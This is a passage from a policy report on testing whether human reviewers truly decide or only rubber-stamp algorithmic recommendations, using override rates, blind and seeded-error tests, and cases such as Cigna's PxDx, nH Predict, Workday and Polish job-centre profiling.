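The filing was part of a lawsuit by six patients. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed some of their claims to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request can't even oversee the software, let alone make the decision themselves. According to Courthouse News, he also thought that treating a medical director who "pushes the button" as having made the decision would contradict the plain language of the insurance plan. At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so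 his ruling helps explain what a review time of 1.2 seconds would mean but doesn't establish that the figure is right.

Most review times will be hard to interpret. Ninety seconds might be plenty for an experienced officer to notice that an applicant has no income, but far too little to review three years of accounts from a self-employed applicant. A time limit is strong evidence that the reviewer isn't really deciding only when it is shorter than the time needed to read what the decision depends on.

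### Override rates: profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. The software then calculated a profile from 24 pieces of data. The system was officially advisory, so the clerk could accept the profile or change it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 profiles. In a later count, the share was below 4%.

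One would expect a 1% override rate both from clerks who never think about the profile and from careful clerks using software that is right 99% of the time, so the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

In Poland, other evidence makes the second explanation unlikely. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider profiles in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work. Many clerks therefore probably accepted profiles they had little faith in.

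But the override rate may also have hidden decisions that clerks did make. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, describes clerks who adjusted the profile to suit the expectations of the person in front of them, which they could do through the answers they entered. For example, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, each with its own effect on the score. A clerk who chose an answer to get the profile she wanted, and then accepted that profile, would be counted as agreeing with the computer.

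Clerks also used the same software in different ways. Many let it make the decision, while others treated its profile as one part of a broader assessment. So the system was advisory in some job centres but not in others, and a national override rate averages across both kinds. An inspector would have to classify each workplace separately.

An override rate is more useful when the system's error rate is also known, because reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of recommendations they change. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers change 1% of recommendations, they have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, they could have corrected them all.

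### Who gets a real review: the ICO's findings on recruitment

Averages can also hide differences between the people affected. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gathered evidence from more than 30 employers that use automated tools in hiring. Many of these tools score applicants on their written answers, tests or video interviews. The ICO's report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions.

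Most of the employers regarded their tools as decision support because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through, according to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In the chapter's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but he starts with the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button and had every candidate's answers available. A green candidate in the same hiring round may get a genuine human decision.

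Review times and override rates should be calculated separately for recommendations to accept and to reject, and for high and low scores, because a combined average can mislead. If a manager spends five minutes on each of 200 green candidates and no time on 800 red ones, his average is one minute per candidate, which doesn't describe either group.

Employers have a reason to skip the red candidates. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending five minutes on each of the 9,900 rejections would take 825 hours, and employers buy the software largely to save that time.

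The ICO's evidence is limited because the employers volunteered, the regulator did not audit them, and the report doesn't say how many had each problem. Employers that agree to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest, which would make the problem more common elsewhere, but the report can't establish this. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company. In that survey, 37% said they automated rejections entirely, which at least suggests the practice isn't rare.

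The findings give good reason to distrust what operators report about themselves. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the effects of new guidance, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In the survey, 84% said they check the system's outputs, 67% said they check them significantly, and only 2% reported no oversight. The hiring managers' employers would presumably also have said that they check outputs.

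The same document reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, and infers that many other systems keep some human involvement. Given the recruitment findings, the figure may be low partly because firms have mislabelled their systems.

### Influence: what happens when the recommendation is hidden

High agreement can arise because the reviewer follows the system or because both of them read the same evidence correctly. To tell these apart, an operator can hide the recommendation in some cases and see what the reviewer does without it. Influence can then be defined as:

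**the rate at which reviewers refuse when shown a recommendation to refuse, minus the rate at which they refuse the same cases without seeing it.**

Suppose loan officers at two banks both refuse 97% of the applicants whom their systems recommend refusing.

| | Refusals when officers see the recommendation | Refusals when they don't | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
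| Second bank | 97% | 60% | 37 points |

Both banks have an override rate of 3%. At the first, officers would have refused nearly all the applicants the system recommends refusing even without its recommendation, so the system changes little. At the second, about 37 of every 100 such applicants lose the loan because the officer saw the recommendation.

An officer can't judge an application afresh after she has seen the recommendation, so in practice the bank has to compare two groups of applications. It takes the applications the system recommends refusing and hides the recommendation for a random half of them. The random choice makes the groups similar enough to treat as the same cases.

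The groups also need to be reasonably large. With 200 applications in each, the second bank's 37 points would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The first bank's 3 points would have a margin of about 4, so the true influence might be zero. With 1,000 in each group, the first bank's margin would shrink to about 2.

Some operators couldn't run this test at all. The loan officer who sees only a score and a recommendation would have nothing to judge if the bank hid them. That is enough to show that the officer isn't making the decisions, because they couldn't reach any without the system.

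The measure can also be too low. An officer who has worked with the same system for five years may have learned to refuse the applicants it refuses, and she will keep doing so when the recommendation is hidden. New officers, or officers from a branch that doesn't use the system, would give a better baseline. Officers may also take more care when the recommendation is hidden because they know someone is comparing the results. This could raise or lower the measure.

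### Following right and wrong recommendations

Good advice ought to change people's minds, so heavy influence on the reviewer doesn't prove that the reviewer has given up the decision. A blood test may lead a doctor who suspected flu to diagnose something else, but she still makes the diagnosis. She would no longer be making it if she accepted the result even when the laboratory had plainly mixed up two patients.

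So the next step is to compare how often reviewers follow right recommendations with how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose a system recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, and 900 of those recommendations are right and 100 are wrong. Two officers each follow 970 of the recommendations.

| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 873 of 900 (97%) | 97 of 100 (97%) | 97% |
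| Officer B | 900 of 900 (100%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 97% |

Officer A overrides the system as often when it is right as when it is wrong, so her overrides are no better than random. Officer B overrides it only when it is wrong. She misses most of its errors, but her judgment decides the outcome for 30 applicants.

Operators often don't know which recommendations were wrong. A bank learns that it shouldn't have approved a loan when the borrower stops paying, but it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have paid. In Poland, people hardly had a correct profile, because the ministry had tuned its formula to put a roughly fixed share of them into each one.

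Appeals reveal errors only among the denials that people appeal. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica also reported on a letter to Cigna from a congressional investigation, which cited an overturn rate of about 80% for a different kind of denial, where the patient needs approval before treatment. If both figures applied to the same 1,000 denials, patients would appeal 50 and win 40. That would prove 4% of the denials wrong and leave 950 unexamined. People with weak cases may not bother to appeal, but many people with strong cases don't either when the bill is $350.

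### Seeded-error tests

An operator can avoid this problem with a seeded-error test, in which it slips recommendations it knows are wrong into the reviewer's caseload and counts how many she catches. A bank might take old applications that two senior officers both considered clearly sound after reviewing the full file without the score. It would attach a recommendation to refuse to each one and mix them into the loan officer's ordinary work.

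Suppose the reviewer catches 5 of 50 cases. Her catch rate is 10%, but the sample is small, and she might have done better or worse with another 50. The simplest formula for a 95% interval gives 10% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50), or about 2% to 18%. That formula is unreliable for counts as low as five. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives about 4% to 21%.

Even at the top of this range, she would miss roughly four in five errors. The test is therefore large enough to show that she is a poor safeguard, but too small to show whether she is better than a colleague who caught 8. If she caught 20 of 200, the range would narrow to about 7% to 15%.

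The catch rate also has to be compared with how often she rejects correct recommendations. If she rejects 10% of those as well, her five catches are probably luck. If she rejects 3%, she is about 7 points more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one.

Several of the bank's choices can distort the result. The errors should not be so absurd that almost anyone would catch them, such as a recommendation to refuse someone with no debts and a very high salary, or so subtle that the senior officers disagree about them, since missing those proves nothing. They also need to be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. At one seeded error per 100 applications, an officer who handles 80 a day would need about three months to get through the 5,000 applications that contain 50 errors. The bank could finish faster by spreading the test over ten officers, but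 then the 10% catch rate might come from one careful officer who caught all five of the errors in their share.

No real applicant should lose a loan because of the test. The bank can prevent this by using old or invented files, as long as it removes the officer's decisions before they take effect.

A low catch rate can have several causes. The officer may trust the score too much, lack the documents that would expose the error, or notice it but decide that asking her manager for consent isn't worth the trouble. These causes need different remedies, and the questions about working conditions can help separate them. Whatever the cause, the system's recommendation settles the outcome for the applicant.

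### Experiments on deference to AI

Researchers have used similar designs to study how readily people defer to AI. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output. Half got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second group scored 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three cases with altered advice, scores on those cases were more than 20 points lower in the second group.

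The doctors evidently didn't accept everything they read, but the training didn't fully protect them. Yet regulators often treat training as a sign of meaningful review. The ICO's draft guidance, for instance, expects reviewers to understand a system's logic, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Training is worth having, but an operator that offers a training certificate as its main evidence hasn't shown that its reviewers catch errors.

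Another experiment from 2025 came closer to measuring influence. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. When participants worked without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases, as much as 40 percentage points above an even split.

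Both experiments used artificial tasks, and nobody was treated or hired as a result. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans might check more carefully than these participants did. She might also check less, since she has 80 applications a day and the doctors had six cases. The experiments make it implausible to assume that a person in the process will catch the system's mistakes, but an operator has to test its own reviewers to find out whether they do.

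### The records an operator needs

None of these measures is possible unless the operator keeps the right records. For each case it needs:

- the recommendation, the version of the system that produced it and the information on the reviewer's screen
- when the reviewer opened the case, which documents she opened and when she decided
- whether she signed the decision individually or in a batch
- her decision and reasons, any changes she made to the data beforehand, and any later change by a manager
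- any complaint or appeal and its result

It also needs to keep the targets, scorecards and warnings it gives to reviewers, including any that mention departures from the system. If it runs blind reviews or seeded-error tests, it should record how it chose the cases and why it considered the seeded recommendations wrong.

Some of these items are easy to overlook. The Polish override rate would have been more informative if job centres had logged changes to the answers as well as changes to the profile. If a bank records only the final decision, nobody can tell whether the loan officer agreed with the score or her manager overruled her. If the bank updates its model without keeping the old version, nobody can later find out what the system would have recommended on slightly different facts.

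The Cigna lawsuit shows that ordinary records can protect an operator, as they should if they are accurate. Cigna argued that three of the six patients had never had a claim denied through PxDx. One of its medical officers stated that every such denial produces a separate letter, and that these three had none. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted Cigna's account, and the three could not continue with the claims that depended on PxDx.

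Operators also need to keep the records long enough. Another patient was challenging a denial from February 2018 in a lawsuit that began in July 2023. He said he had learned about the use of PxDx only from ProPublica's article. If an operator deletes its logs after a year, most of the evidence will be gone before anyone asks for it.

Detailed logging has a drawback for reviewers, because a log of every document a loan officer opens can also be used to watch her. If her manager uses it to ask why she spends longer than her colleagues on refusals, the logging will help create the pressure it was meant to detect. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the detailed logs to an auditor or a separate team, and by keeping individual override rates out of performance reviews.

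## Applying a control test to advisory systems: worked cases

Classifying a system from records and measurements requires choosing which facts count and who loses when the evidence is unclear. The draft test below borrows the form of California's ABC test for workers and applies it to reviewers. It is an illustration with no legal force, and no operator's lawyers have challenged it.

### A draft ABC test for decision authority

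The classifier might be an inspector, a judge or the operator's own compliance staff. They start by presuming that the system decides. The operator can rebut this only by proving all three of these conditions:

- **A.** The reviewer is free of the system's direction in fact.
- **B.** The system answers a different question from the one the reviewer supposedly decides.
- **C.** The reviewer has an independent basis for judgment, which means separate information, competence in the subject and practice in deciding without the system.

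If the operator fails to prove even one of them, the system counts as the decider, and any legal limit on handing that decision to AI applies.

Condition A mirrors the employment condition that the worker is free from the hiring firm's control. The match is imperfect because most reviewers are employees, and the operator directs them in other ways too. Only direction that ties them to the system's output counts. The employment condition also requires freedom under the contract. The draft omits this requirement because an operator that calls its system advisory will already have given the reviewer final authority in writing.

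Condition C mirrors the requirement that the worker has an independently established business. Permission to disagree with a score doesn't give a loan officer grounds for disagreeing, just as a worker who is allowed to start a business doesn't necessarily have one. A contractor can show that she has a business by producing invoices from other customers, but a loan officer rarely decides loans for anyone except her bank. The nearest equivalent for her is practice in deciding loans without the system, which the bank has to arrange.

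Condition B fits least well. In employment law, a judge can use it to classify a parcel company's courier from the kind of work he does. The draft's similar inference is that a reviewer may be adding only her signature if the system has already answered her question. This inference is weaker because two doctors who read the same scan also answer the same question, and the one who reads it later may still be giving a real second opinion.

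### Would condition B fail almost every recommender?

If the classifier reads it literally, yes. A recommendation is an answer to the reviewer's question, so any system that makes one fails.

| The system's output | What the reviewer decides | Condition B, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| "Refuse this loan" | Whether to lend | Fails |
| "Interview this candidate" | Whom to interview | Fails |
| A suggested diagnosis | What illness the patient has | Fails |
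| A credit score | Whether to lend | Passes |
| A warning that a payslip may be forged | Whether to lend | Passes |

The test misclassifies both the diagnostic software and the credit score. Software that suggests diagnoses to clinicians, who keep the final decision, is about as clear an example of an advisory arrangement as researchers have found, yet the test classifies it as deciding. SCHUFA sold credit scores and did not itself refuse credit, so the test would classify its product as advisory, although the EU's highest court held that such a score can be a decision in its own right.

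The credit score case is the easier of the two to fix. The classifier can treat the questions as the same whenever a rule, a target or a settled practice makes the output determine the outcome. A bank would then fail the test if it refused everyone below a cutoff, but could pass if it treated the score as one of several considerations.

That repair doesn't help the clinicians. Most of the systems that operators call advisory make recommendations, so condition B would settle most cases and the classifier would seldom get to A or C. Condition B is easy to apply, and an operator can work out the answer before it buys the software. But a hospital whose doctors catch every bad suggestion would fail it, just like one whose doctors catch none.

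A multi-factor version avoids this by weighing the same facts together:

- what it costs the reviewer to depart from the output
- how much time and information she has
- whether the system answers her question
- how much experience she has, including without the system
- how much seeing the output changes her decisions
- how often she catches wrong outputs

The operator still has the burden of proof, but a recommender can pass if its reviewers are good enough. The result is hard to predict, though, as it was in the cucumber harvesters' case.

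### nH Predict: two accounts of one workplace

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American health scheme for older people. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went to a nursing facility to recover. According to Medscape's summary of the lawsuit, *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, his insurer stopped paying while a physical therapist was still recording weak and paralysed muscles. He stayed until his death about a year later and paid around $150,000.

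The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, software from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how long a patient will need to stay. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls it a "data-driven care support tool" and describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, deal with patients and facilities. A coordinator can approve a longer stay. If she can't tell whether Medicare's criteria cover it, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, and only these doctors can deny coverage.

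The plaintiffs gave a different account in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Neither column of this table contains findings by a court.

| Condition | UnitedHealth's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| A. Free of direction | Doctors make denials without relying on nH Predict, and coordinators schedule reviews on their own clinical judgment | The company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and it disciplined and dismissed staff who deviated |
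| B. Different question | nH Predict helps people plan for discharge, while doctors apply Medicare's coverage criteria | The prediction fixes the moment when payment stops |
| C. Independent basis | Licensed physicians with 8 to 12 weeks of training review each patient's clinical information | The software supplants doctors' judgment, and patients don't get a thorough individual review |

UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies the allegations about the target, the discipline and the replacement of doctors. The plaintiffs based their allegation about the target on reporting by STAT, a health news outlet, but nobody has yet proved it in court.

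If the target existed, its effect would depend on how managers applied it. If they applied it to each patient, 1% of a predicted 20-day stay would be about five hours, which would leave a coordinator no real choice. If they averaged it over 100 such patients, she would have 20 spare days to share among them. She could let one patient stay an extra week, but only by being stricter with others. She would fail condition A either way, although the averaged target would leave her some judgment that could count in her favor under a multi-factor test.

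The result also depends on which decision the classifier examines. UnitedHealth describes the denial, which a doctor makes, but coordinators also use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient should stay. If a coordinator under pressure to meet a target referred patients to a doctor as soon as the predicted date arrived, the software would influence who faces a possible denial and when, even if the doctor never saw its prediction. The patient cares about when coverage ends, and both the coordinator and the doctor affect that.

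nH Predict passes both versions of the test on UnitedHealth's account and fails both on the plaintiffs'. The versions could give different results if each side were partly right. Suppose managers held coordinators to the predicted dates, but the doctors examined every referral properly and let a third of the patients stay. Under the ABC version, the software would count as deciding when coverage ends, because the coordinators weren't free of its direction. Under the multi-factor version, the doctors' review might make up for that, and the software could still count as advisory.

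The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but they derive this from the share of denials that were reversed on appeal or in later proceedings. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. As with Cigna's appeals, the reversals are weak evidence about the denials that nobody challenged.

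The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026) reports that a federal inspector general found higher denial rates at companies using the algorithm, and that patients who appealed those denials almost always won. UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm doesn't dictate how long patients can stay. The higher denial rates are relevant to whether the algorithm controls the decision, although insurers that want to deny more may also be the ones that hire naviHealth. The reversals add little to that evidence, because denials are usually reversed on appeal with or without naviHealth. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, puts the reversal rate at 97% for naviHealth's cases and about 95% for denied nursing stays in general. Rates that close don't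 point to nH Predict as the cause, since a hurried doctor with no software could also issue denials that are usually reversed.

Comparisons over time would be better evidence. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, and the company says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using it for approvals in advance of a stay. If denials of advance approval rose after the first date and fell after the second, the software probably influenced them. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after 2019. But naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived together with its software, so we can't tell which of them caused the increase.

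### What the Minnesota court has and hasn't decided

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law displaces them. The two remaining claims concern the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court has to determine whether the company kept to that. Uber relied on its documents to deny control, but here the patients are relying on UnitedHealth's document because it promises a human decision. The court can therefore ask who decides without looking past the contract.

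In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the nH Predict software works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care, as well as documents from its internal AI review board. It doesn't have to produce the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the software.

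The records she ordered contain most of what a classifier needs for conditions A and C, because disciplinary files, unlike source code, can show whether a coordinator was free to disagree. Her order also covers policies and training back to January 2017, which allows a comparison with the period before nH Predict. She refused the request for policies at rehabilitation and long-term hospitals because naviHealth doesn't use the software there. That is reasonable for a contract claim, but those hospitals would give a classifier a useful comparison group, since the same company works there without it.

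Judge Elkins expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) stated that no fact witnesses had given depositions and that neither side had filed arguments on whether the case could proceed as a class action. On 1 September, Elkins allowed the company to add a defence about regulator-approved insurance rates and moved the deadline for disclosing the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

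### Workday: taking part in a decision or carrying out criteria

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company for race, age and disability discrimination, and four other applicants over forty joined him. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, they allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and employers rejected them almost every time without an interview.

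Workday wasn't the employer, so the court had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. In that July 2024 ruling, Judge Rita Lin distinguished software that only carries out an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She held that the plaintiffs had plausibly described the second kind.

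Suppose a hospital tells its software to reject any applicant without a nursing licence. The software applies a criterion that the hospital chose. If it also ranks the licensed nurses by its own estimate of how suitable they are, it adds a judgment that nobody at the hospital has made.

This distinction helps to establish whether the vendor shares responsibility with the employer, but the draft test is whether a person judges the individual case. The hospital is responsible for the licence filter's criterion, but if the database wrongly lists a nurse as unlicensed, the software rejects her and no person notices. An operator that says its software "only applies our criteria" has therefore not shown that a reviewer decides.

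The plaintiffs describe Workday's tools as a system that scores, sorts, ranks or screens applicants. On that description, the tools answer the same question as the recruiter, which is whom to take forward. Under condition B of the ABC version, they would therefore be presumed to decide at every employer that uses them. The results for conditions A and C would vary by employer, since one employer's recruiters might read every application while another's open only the top 50. Anyone applying a multi-factor test would have to investigate each employer, or at least a sample. Condition B therefore makes group claims easier, as it did for Dynamex's drivers.

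Judge Lin faced a similar problem in May 2025. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday argued that the applicants couldn't proceed together because its tools' effects might differ between employers. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she disagreed. In her view, the main issue was whether the system disadvantaged applicants over 40, and common evidence could settle this however much weight particular employers gave the recommendations.

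This is not a ruling that the software makes the decisions, because there is reason to apply discrimination law when a biased recommendation puts a 55-year-old at a disadvantage, even if a recruiter makes the final choice and sometimes picks him anyway. Showing a breach of a rule that entitles him to a human decision requires evidence of what the recruiter did. The same software could therefore fall within the discrimination rule at every employer, while its use breaches the human-decision rule at only some of them.

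The court hasn't found that Workday's tools discriminate. Its 2025 order let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. After the parties exchange evidence, Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations are too different for a joint case. People of Color in Tech (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence", which is true of this preliminary decision.

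Since then Judge Lin has mostly ruled against Workday on points of law. She rejected the company's argument, reported by HR Dive, that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants challenge practices that look neutral but harm older people more. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination statute to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a link to the state because Workday designs and runs its screening tools from there. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

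### A lending desk, with all the figures

The lawsuits lack most of the numbers needed to classify a system, so the next example uses invented ones. A bank receives 800 applications for small loans each working day, or 16,000 in a 20-day month. It could staff the work in two ways.

At the fast desk, each officer handles 80 applications a day using software that recommends approving or refusing. At the full-file desk, each officer handles 16 a day. The software there reads the applicant's bank statements, calculates how much money is left at the end of a typical month and lists any missing documents, but it makes no recommendation. An "adverse output" in the table means a recommendation to refuse at the fast desk and a finding of no monthly surplus at the full-file desk.

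| | Fast desk | Full-file desk |
|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| What the officer has | Application form and recommendation | Full file, and she can phone the applicant |
| What it takes to depart from the output | Written reasons and a manager's consent | The same short written reasons as any other decision |
| Practice without the software | None | One day a month |
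| Refusals after an adverse output | 99% | 81% |
| Refusals of similar applicants when the output is hidden | 58% | 78% |
| Influence of the output | 41 points | 3 points |
| Seeded errors caught | 12 of 200 (6%) | 148 of 200 (74%) |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | 0.4% | 2% |
| Officers needed | 10 | 50 |

The fast desk fails both versions of the test. It fails A because officers need a manager's consent to depart from the recommendation, B because the software answers the question they are meant to answer, and C because they have neither the bank statements nor any practice at deciding without the software. In the multi-factor version, nothing else in the table is strong enough to outweigh these failures.

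Suppose the software recommends 4,000 refusals a month and 400 of them are wrong. If officers catch real errors as often as seeded ones, they correctly approve 24 of those 400 applicants and wrongly refuse the other 376. They also approve 16 applicants whom the software was right to refuse. In total, they depart from 40 of the recommendations to refuse, or 1%, and follow the other 99%, which matches the figure in the table.

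The bank's one good reply is that officers working alone from an application form would make more mistakes than the software does. When the recommendation is hidden, they approve 42% of these applicants, although only 10% should get a loan. This is a sensible argument for automating the decision openly and accepting the legal duties that follow, but it isn't evidence that the officers decide.

**The full-file desk passes both versions of the test.** Officers can depart from the output without asking anyone, and they have the information and practice to do so. The software estimates how much money the applicant has left each month, and officers decide whether to lend. No rule requires them to refuse an applicant because of that figure, and 19% of applicants with no surplus still get a loan, perhaps because they have savings or are about to finish paying for a car. The measured influence is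 3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 at 1,000 applications per group, so the true figure could be zero.

At £25 an hour for an officer's time, each decision costs £2.50 at the fast desk and £12.50 at the full-file desk. Over 16,000 applications, the bank pays an extra £160,000 a month for human decisions.

The two versions of the test give different results if the bank adds the fast desk's recommendation to the full-file desk and changes nothing else. Suppose officers then overrule 140 of 200 wrong recommendations to refuse, or 70%, and still overrule 2% of the right ones. Of the 400 applicants whom the software wrongly recommends refusing each month, 280 would get a loan because an officer judged their case. Another 72 people would get loans that the bank should have refused. The desk easily passes the multi-factor version, but under the ABC version, condition B alone makes the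 software the decider.

If applicants are legally entitled to have a person judge their case, the multi-factor test gives the right result, because the officers' judgment clearly changes what happens to people. Condition B would therefore work better as a trigger for the presumption than as something the operator must prove. A system that answers the reviewer's question, or whose output becomes the outcome because of a rule or target, would be presumed to decide unless the operator proved conditions A and C. The presumption would not cover software that only supplies facts. The EU's directive on platform work uses a similar trigger.

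This change would make the test somewhat less predictable, because a bank could no longer tell from the software alone whether it would fail. It would also make the 1% target even more important in the UnitedHealth case. If the plaintiffs proved that the target existed, it would trigger the presumption, and the company would have to show that its staff were free to disagree.

### The order of work

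A classifier can work through a case in six steps. The order matters because an early mistake, such as examining the wrong decision, makes the later measurements useless.

1. **State the rule's purpose.** Write down what the rule is supposed to give the affected person. If it is protection from a biased recommendation, evidence of influence may be enough. If it is a decision by a person, the classifier has to find out whether a person makes one.

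2. **Fix the unit of decision.** "Lending" is too broad, while "refusing small loans to applicants with low scores" is about right. List everyone who acts between the system's output and the outcome, including people like naviHealth's coordinators, who can't refuse anything themselves. Treat acceptances and refusals as separate units.

3. **Collect the records.** Do this before announcing any test, so that the records show ordinary work. Ask for targets, disciplinary files and training materials as well as logs, and for material from before the system arrived. If the records show that reviewers spend two seconds on each refusal, the classifier can skip the testing.

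4. **Test.** Hide the output in some cases and seed errors in others. Choose the passing mark before seeing any results, because a catch rate of 40% will look acceptable to an operator that has just scored 40%. No law supplies the number, so the classifier has to justify it. One reasonable starting point is how many of the same errors experienced reviewers catch with the full file and plenty of time.

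5. **Classify.** Give a separate answer for each unit, with the evidence for each condition. A bank's software may decide refusals for people with low scores and only advise on everyone else. Where the evidence is unclear, say so and apply the burden of proof. An operator that loses on missing records can then see what it should have kept.

6. **Set a date to test again.** A year is a sensible default, with an earlier test if the operator changes the model, the targets or the workload. Suppose the bank cuts its full-file desk from 50 officers to 20. Each officer now has 40 applications a day and 12 minutes for each. The software and the written policy are the same as before, but few officers will have time to read three months of bank statements, so the bank can't rely on last year's result.

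## Anticipating redesign: how firms avoid control tests

A bank that cuts its full-file desk from 50 officers to 20 may only want to save money. But once a test for decision authority exists, a bank can also redesign its lending desk to pass it. Firms have long done this with employment tests, and their methods give some idea of what to expect from operators of AI systems.

Some firms change only the wording of their contracts. Autoclenz gave its car valeters a written right to send substitutes, but they went on working as before. Other firms change how people work. In 2020, after California's legislature had adopted the ABC test, Uber let many drivers there see a trip's destination before accepting it and set their fares as multiples of Uber's standard price. Its London drivers could do neither, which counted against Uber in the UK Supreme Court. Uber withdrew the price-setting in 2021,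 a few months after California's voters had exempted its drivers from the test. In Britain, after losing in the Supreme Court that year, Uber began to guarantee drivers the minimum wage, but only from the moment they accept a trip, although the tribunal had also counted the time they spent waiting.

To tell whether a firm has changed its practice or only its wording, a court can compare the working day before and after, although a new freedom may be real before anyone has used it. The court can also ask what control the firm gave up. If a manager still expects every valeter at eight o'clock, the firm has not given up control over start times, whatever the new contract allows.

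### A right to send someone else: Deliveroo

In November 2016 a trade union asked Deliveroo, a food-delivery platform, to negotiate over the pay and conditions of riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. Deliveroo refused, so the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise a union. For the application to succeed, the riders had to be workers in law, which meant they must have agreed to do the work personally.

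In May 2017, shortly before the first hearing, Deliveroo issued new contracts. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), the earlier contract had involved much more control, including strict uniform requirements. Under the new one, riders could wear what they liked, work for competitors and send almost anyone in their place without asking, even after accepting an order. The rider had to pay the substitute and was responsible for the substitute's mistakes.

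The committee found this puzzling. A rider who could turn down any order had little need for a substitute, and it seemed odd for Deliveroo to select and train riders who could then hand the job to a stranger. Few riders used the right to send a substitute, but one testified that he did so regularly and kept 15 to 20% of the fee. Deliveroo did not object or check who was riding. The committee concluded that the right was genuine, so the riders had not undertaken to work personally and the union's claim failed. It seems to have accepted that Deliveroo could introduce the new terms even if it did so to defeat the claim.

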